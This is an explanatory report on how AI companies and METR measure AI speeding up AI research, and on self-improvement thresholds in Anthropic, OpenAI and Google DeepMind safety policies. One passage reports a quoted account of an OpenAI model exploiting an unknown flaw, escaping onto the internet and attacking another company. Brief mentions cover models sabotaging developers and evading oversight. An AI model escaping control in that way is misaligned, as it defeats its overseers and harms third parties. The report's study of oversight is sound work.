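In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported a fourfold gain in output from using AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude small jobs they took on only because AI made them easy. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about their answers.

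With 130 answers, chance has only a modest effect on the median. But a larger poll wouldn't correct an error that most respondents share. People who use AI every day may no longer know how long their work would take without it, and people who build an AI model may want to believe it helps.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR reviewed this part of the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. METR criticized the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

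One wrong answer can matter in a small survey. Even if 20 randomly chosen employees all say a model can't do their job, up to 14% of the whole staff could still think it can (at 95% confidence). They could be the employees who have learned to use it best.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By the time of its review, its own tests had provided further evidence, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a whole field of research. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed. A commitment should therefore specify whether the resolver must decide from the company's published evidence alone or may also use other evidence. METR also objected that the report had considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

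### Timing people with and without AI

A trial that METR published in 2025 found that developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had done so by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

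A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took 119 minutes with it, but felt like 80. The developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error in March 2026, their real gain would be a factor of 2.7, not 4. By Greenblatt's formula, AI progress would then be about 1.5 times as fast as without AI, instead of 1.75. But the developers used the tools of early 2025 and most had little practice with them, so Anthropic's staff probably didn't make exactly the same error.

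METR then ran a larger trial with newer tools. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers about 4% less. The margins of error for both groups included zero effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because some developers had refused to take part, or had held back certain tasks, to avoid working without AI. The trial was therefore missing many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

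As AI improves, fewer people will agree to work without it, so comparing work done with and without AI will become harder. Comparing a new model with an older one, as METR did with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, avoids this problem but doesn't measure the total gain from AI. METR has also analyzed 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's sessions with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on their gains. Transcripts can give only an upper limit because people choose which tasks to hand to AI, and they would never have done some of those tasks themselves.

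### What company records can add

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and whether people can still oversee it. Some are tests and surveys like those above, and others come from a company's accounts, computers and internal rules.

One metric is the capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes to computing. For example, a company might spend $2 billion on research computing and $1 billion on researchers, a capital share of 67%. If it spends $5 billion on computing and $1.25 billion on researchers the next year, the share rises to 80%. The increase could mean that AI agents are doing work that people used to do, but it could also mean that the company is running larger experiments or paying more for chips.

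Chan and colleagues' metric of how companies use their computing power would help separate these explanations. Automation is a likely cause if much of the extra $3 billion pays for running agents, but the rise in the capital share is weak evidence of automation if nearly all of the money pays for training models. Falling prices can hide automation in both metrics, because a company could give agents far more work without spending more on them.

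The metric for researcher time would use software to record how researchers divide their day. If they used to spend 40% of their time on coding and now spend 5%, AI has probably taken over most of the coding. The hours don't measure how much the remaining work matters, since a researcher can spend ten minutes choosing an experiment that occupies agents for a month.

The records also need to show whether human supervision makes a difference. Chan and colleagues suggest counting the defects in AI-generated work and comparing the counts at different levels of supervision. If unreviewed code had as few defects as carefully reviewed code of the same difficulty, the reviewers would be adding little. This comparison would help distinguish work that needs supervision from work that is supervised only because the rules require it. A list of what AI systems may do without approval isn't enough to make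 that distinction, because it shows only what the rules are.

Another proposal, similar to a small version of Cotra's removal test, is for a company to give the same tasks to people, to AI and to teams of both. If the teams solved 60 tasks, AI alone 55 and people alone 20, removing the people would reduce output by 8% and removing the AI would reduce it by 67%, so AI would have passed parity on those tasks. Such trials are expensive, and the result would depend on how many of the tasks required someone to decide what was worth doing.

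Outsiders can check only some of these metrics. Chan and colleagues think independent researchers could start by using public sources to estimate how many AI researchers there are and how computing power is used. An accountant could check the capital share against payrolls and computing bills, but would need a rule for separating research costs from the costs of serving customers. Only the company can collect data on researchers' time, and it would have to protect its employees' privacy before letting anyone inspect the data.

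Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting of the more sensitive metrics, including capital share and the use of AI in major decisions. Governments might publish only totals for the whole industry. This would protect trade secrets but couldn't settle a bet about one company, whereas giving a trusted evaluator access to the records could. Mowshowitz notes that METR's investigators at Anthropic saw figures for training compute and test scores for unreleased models, among other things.

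A company that must pause when a metric reaches a certain level has a reason to keep the metric below that level. For example, it could move agents' costs into a different budget or hire more people to approve the agents' work. Using several metrics makes this harder, because moving costs between budgets wouldn't change researchers' time or the number of defects.

| Evidence | What it measures | How it fails | Who can check it |
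|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of checkable task that a model completes half the time | Too few long tasks, and human times that are often estimates | METR, or anyone with the model and the tasks |
| Training-speed task | Skill at making a given piece of code faster | The score depends on how slow the original code was | Anthropic, unless it shares the code |
| Judgment tasks | Quality of work that a program can't score | Few tasks, and graders may change their standards | Other experts who grade the same work |
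| Staff survey | How much people think AI helps them | Shared overestimates, small samples, unclear questions | An outside body that runs the survey |
| Randomized trial | Time that AI saves on particular tasks | People refuse to work without AI | Researchers who repeat the trial |
| Success on employees' tasks | Share of real work that agents finish without help | The mix of tasks changes | An auditor who reads a sample |
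| Capital share and use of computing power | Whether spending is moving from people to AI | Larger experiments look like automation, and falling prices hide it | An accountant or a government, and outsiders roughly |
| Researcher time | Which work people still do | Hours don't show how much a decision matters | An auditor with access to the company's data |
| Defects by level of supervision | Whether people's checking still improves the work | Nobody notices some defects | An auditor who can inspect the code and its history |

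## Self-improvement thresholds in company policies and public rules

Under AI companies' safety policies, evidence of this kind creates duties, usually in an if-then form. If a model reaches a stated level of ability, the company must have stated safeguards in place before it goes further. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published such a policy.

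The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds. The company could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold, but only after putting the required safeguards in place and checking that the model didn't need stronger ones.

The if-then form lets people support the same rule even if they disagree about when AI will reach the threshold. Someone who expects that in 20 years gives up very little by agreeing to a demanding duty, and someone who expects it next year gets the protection they want. But both halves have to be precise, because a company could use a vague "if" to choose when the duty begins, or a vague "then" to choose what the duty is.

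The table compares the self-improvement thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026).

| Threshold | What it tests | Baseline | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated R&D | Automation of all its research staff, or acceleration | The pace of progress without much help from AI | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | Outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, and a delay in some competitive situations |
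| OpenAI: High | How much the model helps researchers | The same researchers in 2024 | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Stronger security |
| OpenAI: Critical | Ability of a research agent, or acceleration | The pace of progress in 2024 | The same | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google: acceleration level 1 | Acceleration | "Historical rates" | Internal bodies that Google doesn't name | Stronger security, and a written safety argument before some uses |
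| Google: automation level 1 | Automation of a research team | The team's cost | The same | The same, with a higher level of security |

### Anthropic's current wording

Anthropic will consider its threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. This test of automation has the same weakness as Cotra's removal test, since no company will dismiss its researchers to find out whether AI can replace them. The allowance for cost makes little difference. If AI keeps getting 13 times cheaper each year, as Epoch AI estimates, AI researchers that cost five times as much as people would cost the same in about eight months.

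The second case is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, meaning that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate of two baselines. One is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The other is the fastest rate it has observed without such help, sustained over at least three generations of models.

The rate of progress has to be double the higher of two baselines, which are the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much and the rate people would now reach without AI. Suppose the first baseline was 15 points a year on some index. If more computing power would now let people reach 20 points without AI, the actual rate must be 40. If new ideas have become so hard to find that people would manage only 10, the actual rate must still be 30.

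It must also be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to AI doing research or engineering. People worried about AI self-improvement should like the wording, because "plausible" doesn't require proof and "expect" means Anthropic doesn't have to wait for a full year of faster progress.

The threshold's last clause favors skeptics because it requires acceleration of a kind that, if the trend continued, would probably lead to even greater acceleration. This brings the threshold close to the milestone of self-sustaining improvement. A company whose progress doubled in pace and then gradually slowed might not meet it. In the earlier example of two companies that each handed their research to AI, measurements could distinguish lasting acceleration from a single jump only after the third doubling, eight to eleven months later. Anthropic could therefore observe a doubled pace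 and still have grounds to wait.

Even then, the policy doesn't automatically require a pause. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, and its public risk report leaves out information an outside researcher would need, Anthropic must show a nearly unredacted version to at least one external reviewer. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and has 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic also plans to log and analyze all its critical AI development work, and to fund ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers.

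Anthropic promises to delay development in only two competitive situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak safety measures, the situation that people worried about a race fear most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it would make that decision itself.

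Anthropic's public statements also define self-improvement differently from its policy. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company described recursive self-improvement as AI systems designing, building and training their successors without people driving each step. In July, Anthropic wrote that its policy threshold should capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". But the pace of progress could double while people still drove every step. Anthropic could then truthfully say both that it had crossed its threshold and that its models were not building their own successors.

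### From an entry-level researcher to double the pace

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The first version had no threshold for AI research, but it had one for autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without people. In October 2024, Anthropic reduced this threshold to a checkpoint that led only to more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought that such abilities at the level it had first considered required stronger safeguards.

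The October 2024 version added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. Anthropic reasoned that such a model could cause rapid, unpredictable advances that outpaced the company's ability to evaluate them.

Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance. Instead, it would argue that each model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds. The company said that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. This is reasonable, given how quickly benchmarks saturate, but it meant outsiders could no longer know in advance which result would count.

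In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next level of safeguards before a model reached the current one, because it had found that dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups.

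In October 2025, Anthropic practiced one of the duties tied to a threshold that its models hadn't reached. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a report on whether the company's deployed models might cause a catastrophe by acting against its wishes. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible, and METR reviewed their work.

Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. It had previously promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause, and quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if only careful companies paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, and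 the world could become less safe.

Critics could reply that Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. But the promise was less firm than it seemed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the new version, predicts that some people will be upset, but points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

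The current policy also drops the threshold for entry-level research. Anthropic had associated that level mainly with the risk of AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which the policy now covers separately. Because the policy no longer calls for Anthropic to announce that it has automated an entry-level researcher, a bet made in 2025 on the date of that announcement might never be settled.

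Anthropic changed the remaining threshold again in April and July 2026. It called the April changes "mostly clarificatory" but said the changes to this threshold were partly substantive and brought it closer to what the company had meant.

The July change dealt with a case that Anthropic's staff had discussed. Suppose new ideas had become so hard to find that AI progress would have fallen to half its old pace, but AI kept it at the old pace. Progress would be twice as fast as people could have achieved alone, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this shouldn't count, since there would be a good argument that the steady pace would continue. Settling the question was useful because many skeptics expect this future. In the same note, Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

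Anthropic gave its reasons before announcing any result, which suggests the change was an honest correction. But the company sees its own data months before anyone else, so outsiders can't tell what it already knew when it made the change. In August, a month later, Anthropic reported that its research was not yet twice as fast. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's clearest tests had stopped registering improvements, so it had to rely more on judgment.

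The Next Web also found a more suspicious change in Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic had explained that the new wording better matched the danger it was concerned about. Even if that's true, the change may have affected the result, because the August report said that Anthropic's models might give attackers significant help but didn't meet the new threshold.

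Anthropic could answer this suspicion by reporting its results under both the old and new wording for a year after each change. It already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, so this would take little extra work.

METR had objected that Anthropic's February case considered only full automation. The July policy acknowledges that earlier thresholds with lighter duties might be sensible, but doesn't include any. Mowshowitz, who has often criticized the company, was more positive about the reports themselves. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he credited Anthropic with disclosing a lot of information that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

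### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's framework, unlike Anthropic's policy, has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This level measures how much a model helps researchers, not whether it can automate their work. Fixing the year is useful because researchers' growing dependence on AI can't change the baseline. But staff hired since then have no 2024 baseline at OpenAI, and the company doesn't specify how much more a researcher would achieve with such an assistant.

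Reaching High for self-improvement has few consequences. The only specific safeguard OpenAI lists for it is security that meets its High standard. A High rating for biological risks requires the same security, and OpenAI was already treating the GPT-5.6 models as High for those risks in July 2026, according to its safety report on them. When GPT-6.2 Astra reached High for self-improvement in November, it was also rated High for biological risks, so the new rating added no specific safeguard to those already required.

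OpenAI describes the Critical level as recursive self-improvement, "i.e., fully automated AI R&D", and gives two signs of it. The early sign is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The late sign is a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is making the step from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. This pace must last "for several months".

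Five times the old pace is a much higher bar than Anthropic's doubling. If compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress, algorithms must improve nine times as fast for a fivefold speedup and three times as fast for a doubling. Forethought's median estimate is that fully automating AI research would make software progress eight times as fast. Under the same assumption of equal contributions, overall progress would then be only 4.5 times as fast. OpenAI could therefore automate all its research without seeing the fivefold speedup it treats as the late sign of full automation.

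*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, argues that both signs come too late. Six months at five times the 2024 pace would produce 30 months' worth of progress. The critique adds the progress made during the acceleration to that pace and estimates a total of about three years' worth before OpenAI has to act. It also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generation of improvement, a superhuman researcher or "several months".

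The critique proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months of full-time work (about 330 hours), roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading conference accepts. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach that level in about 13 months. This criterion is much easier to apply, and OpenAI wouldn't be the one judging whether it had been met. But METR would need tasks that take people hundreds of hours, and timing people on much shorter tasks is already expensive.

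OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Test scores inform the rating, but the group also uses "holistic judgment". According to the critique, self-improvement was the only tracked category for which OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 named no outside evaluators. In its report on GPT-6.2, OpenAI lists tests for the Critical level in biology and cybersecurity, but for self-improvement it lists only tests for High and some additional assessments.

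If a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is the strongest duty in the three policies, but OpenAI writes the standard, so it can end the halt.

A Critical rating for self-improvement might lead to new safeguards and a launch within months, as happened in cybersecurity. In July 2026, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* quoted Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network. He described an OpenAI model that had exploited an unknown flaw, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. If this wasn't Critical, he said, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave a model its first Critical rating for cybersecurity and described stronger safeguards for release. Eleven weeks later, it launched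 two GPT-6.2 models that EconoTimes reports it had also rated Critical for cybersecurity.

OpenAI has revised its framework less often than Anthropic has revised its own. The April 2025 version was the first change since December 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI separated self-improvement from the old Model Autonomy category because rapid, hard-to-track acceleration is a distinct danger that requires different tests. It dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in its decisions.

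In April 2025, when none of its models was Critical in any category, OpenAI expected to update its framework again before one was. A model has since reached Critical for cybersecurity but not for self-improvement, so OpenAI could still change the self-improvement definition before a model meets it. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor.

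### Google DeepMind's two levels

Google has one threshold for acceleration and one for automation. A model reaches the acceleration threshold when people have used it to speed up AI development and, as a result, progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google doesn't specify how large the acceleration must be or which years set the historical rate. The threshold also counts only acceleration that has already happened, so a model that Google expects to double the pace of progress next month could still be below it today.

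A model reaches the second level when it could do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that tries to make AI more capable, at a roughly comparable total cost. This wording fails the clarity test because "any" could mean one team or every team. A model that could replace a team of four people who tune training code would qualify under the first reading. The second would require a model that could replace nearly all of Google's AI researchers, which could happen years apart from the first.

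Google can sensibly use its own rate of progress as evidence, because it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research. By contrast, a company testing whether a model could help build a weapon has to allow for attackers who try harder than its testers did.

At either level, Google requires a written safety argument before it releases the model or uses it internally in high-risk ways, but not before it develops the model further. It also recommends security level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, on a scale by the research institute RAND. Google can accept less if, for example, its security matches that of other companies with similar models. It argues that the whole field would have to adopt level 4.

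Since May 2024, Google has published four versions of the framework. Google DeepMind (2025) said it sharpened its definitions that September to identify the threats that needed the strictest governance. In April 2026, it merged the sections on AI research and on models acting against people's wishes, and added an earlier warning level for models that might evade basic oversight. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member at the research organization GovAI, welcomes the new level but calls its definition vague. It also criticizes Google for not saying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

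### Red lines and laws

Public texts could provide a definition that no company can rewrite. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on several red lines, one of which is that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This red line also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies even when a model trains a different model instead of changing itself.

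The phrase "approval and assistance" is hard to apply. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that rewrites its own code, makes and tests its changes without a person approving each one. If approving the experiment is enough, its researchers gave approval, although they didn't assist with the individual changes. If someone must approve and help with every change, the system has crossed the red line. Even a manager who approves a training run without reading anything has given explicit approval, and a technician who replaces a broken chip has arguably given assistance. A company could therefore automate nearly all its research and claim that it hasn't crossed the line.

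The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026, but leaves the choice of limits to them. Its organizers' examples include a ban on AI systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without explicit human authorization. The word "significantly" could exempt a coding agent that makes minor fixes to its own tools, but without a numerical threshold or a designated judge, a company and its critics would each decide for themselves what counts as significant.

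Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies with the most capable models should consider abilities including self-improvement and the automation of AI research when they look for risks. The code doesn't set a threshold for either, and companies define their own measurable risk tiers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law. The framework has tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but none for self-improvement.

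California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) doesn't define self-improvement either. It concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines by their results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The causes it lists include a model evading its developer's control, but a model that doubles the pace of AI research would count only if it contributed to such an incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on safety frameworks that companies write themselves.

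These laws could still make it harder to move a threshold quietly. California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to explain any material change within 30 days. Whether this protects a self-improvement threshold depends on which document contains it. Anthropic addresses the law's definition of catastrophic risk in a separate compliance framework, so a regulator would first have to establish that the law covers the company's promise to act on a doubling of AI progress.

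## Did Anthropic cross its own threshold in 2026?

Anthropic published the current wording of its threshold in July 2026. The threshold requires AI capabilities to advance at twice the earlier pace, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In August, Anthropic reported that it hadn't reached the threshold. In November, the company told investors that it might do so imminently, METR judged that the company might already have done so in July, and Cotra concluded that it had crossed the threshold. All three accepted that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

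### Two versions of the August report

In the public version of its August risk report, which covers the models it had on July 15, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Mowshowitz's review quotes Anthropic's view that a doubling would be a "potential early warning". Anthropic considered the most acute outcome to be a later stage in which automated research compounds, producing an effective scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. The lower end of that range is fairly close to the warning level, because a company whose effective compute normally grows ninefold a year would reach a thousandfold at only a little over three times its usual pace.

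*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version it gave METR. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

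The public wording was literally accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers couldn't tell from it whether the figure was 1.3 or 1.97, and only 1.97 would have shown them that Anthropic was about to reach its threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

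In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic would also cross its threshold if AI could replace all its researchers. The evidence that it hadn't crossed it this way was stronger. One test, CoBench, gives a model problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved and measures how often it finds the cause. An unreleased model called Model 2 succeeded on 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. The comparison with Mythos Preview favors Model 2, because Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could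 reliably solve.

On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz considers about a month of progress. He suspects the index understates Model 2's ability because Anthropic built the model mainly for internal work. If so, an index of general ability could miss some of the gains that matter most for self-improvement.

### What "may imminently meet" commits Anthropic to

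In the first week of November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could have been the largest such offering ever. Companies doing this in the United States must describe the risks to their business in a filing for investors called an S-1. Cotra quotes Anthropic's statement in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

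The word "may" makes this a weak statement, and companies have legal reasons to mention risks that might never happen. But the threshold covers progress that Anthropic either observes or expects, so if Anthropic expected its pace to double within weeks, it would already have met the threshold on a plain reading. By writing "may", the company avoided saying whether it expected this.

### What METR examined

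METR's investigators spent August 12 to October 29 working with Anthropic's data, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They saw test scores for released and unreleased models, records of training and computing power, staffing data and employee surveys. They also saw Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Without those dates, outsiders see a model only when it launches, although employees may have been using it for months to help build its successor.

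Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for the models that mattered most to the recent trend.

| What METR considered | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| A leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
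| The index under other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| All the evidence, in the judgment of most of the team | About 2 |

The team members didn't all agree on the last figure, and said neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised them. They relied partly on evidence they couldn't publish.

### What the redactions prevent outsiders from checking

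Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some items were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

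Readers can still check part of the argument, because METR published its graph of the capability index and anyone can fit a different line to the points. But readers can't check most of the other evidence for acceleration, or METR's reasons for crediting most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of what might slow future progress.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the one it could publish. This is a fair reading, since the team's overall estimate of about 2 is slightly higher than the index's 1.9. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could support several interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. An outsider who saw everything might conclude something different. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much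 more than would be ideal".

In a post that Brinsa describes, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. A company worried about a race has a reason to keep such methods secret, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether it has crossed its threshold. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the unredacted report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

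### The disagreement over the data

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Taken at face value, it gives roughly a 40% chance that Anthropic had at least doubled its pace.

METR's other analyses show that this interval is too narrow. The index estimates the models' abilities and the difficulty of the tasks from the same results. When a new model solves tasks that the previous one failed, its gain in ability depends on how much harder those tasks are than the earlier ones. METR had to assume how difficulty is spread across tasks, and different assumptions gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the index alone can't show whether the speed-up is above or below 2.

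It's also unclear whether Anthropic's models began improving faster or made a single large jump. Suppose models had been gaining 15 points a year, and one unusually large model added an extra 6. That year's gain would be 21 points, 1.4 times the usual, even though the underlying pace hadn't changed. In its August report, Anthropic put Mythos Preview several months ahead of the trend but didn't think AI had caused the jump.

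Mowshowitz considers a single jump a valid reading of the public models alone, but thinks the newer internal models rule it out. Including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic report on a Haiku model. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, offers a reading between the two. dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace matched the points quite well.

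On dprkay's reading, Anthropic's research has become faster but hasn't doubled its pace. The fit is rough, since dprkay chose where to put the jump after seeing the data. Two of the unreleased models also had the same dates as public ones, and dprkay inferred that they were different versions of the same underlying models. If so, they provide less independent evidence of a faster pace than two separately trained models would.

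The distinction between a one-time jump and a lasting change matters because the threshold requires acceleration that would probably lead to more. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra argues that each gain could make the next one faster, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A one-time jump wouldn't justify that extrapolation, and it takes months to observe the doublings needed to rule out such a jump.

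A separate objection is that much of the evidence comes from well-specified tasks. Salvaggio raised it, and METR itself acknowledged it. More data from such tasks wouldn't answer it. Anthropic would have to decide whether its threshold covers only progress on such tasks or also progress on the messier work of deciding what to try.

### The disagreement over the baseline

METR's main analysis compares recent progress with a baseline period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR also wrote that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. Cotra describes the baseline as the twelve months before October 2025. These three baselines would give the same speed-up only if Anthropic's earlier progress had been steady.

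METR noted that Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. The threshold's baseline is the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations before AI helped much, which is more demanding than the average METR used. If models gained an average of 15 points a year in the earlier period and now gain 29, the speed-up over that average is 1.9. If three generations within that period had gained 18 points a year, the speed-up under the policy's rule would be 1.6.

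METR's baseline also begins in March 2024, before any company had released the reasoning models that Epoch AI linked to faster progress, so it averages a slower period with a faster one.

Including other developers lowers METR's estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's models had fallen behind the field and then caught up. If so, some of its acceleration came from copying or rediscovering improvements that competitors had already made. A skeptic could reasonably prefer the industry-wide estimate, but a company's threshold is supposed to measure what is happening in that company.

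### The disagreement over AI's contribution

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. That figure was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

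Anthropic's staff also estimated, through emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence. Even an exact figure would measure labor uplift, which has to be much larger than the speed-up in AI progress it produces.

Tadepalli's objection, which would lower AI's share to less than half, is about the computing power used for experiments. METR's finding about training compute doesn't address it, because a company can run many more experiments without making its training runs grow faster. This disagreement matters less under Cotra's reading of the threshold. She compares progress with the earlier rate and then asks whether the doubling is plausibly due to AI. A share of 40% might still be "substantial", and the policy requires only that a substantial share be plausible.

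It matters much more under the policy's other baseline, the pace people would now reach without significant help from AI. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed. Without AI, progress would still be 1.2 times as fast as before. The threshold is double that, or 2.4 times the old pace, so Anthropic would still be below it. If AI accounted for only half of the extra speed, the threshold would be three times the old pace.

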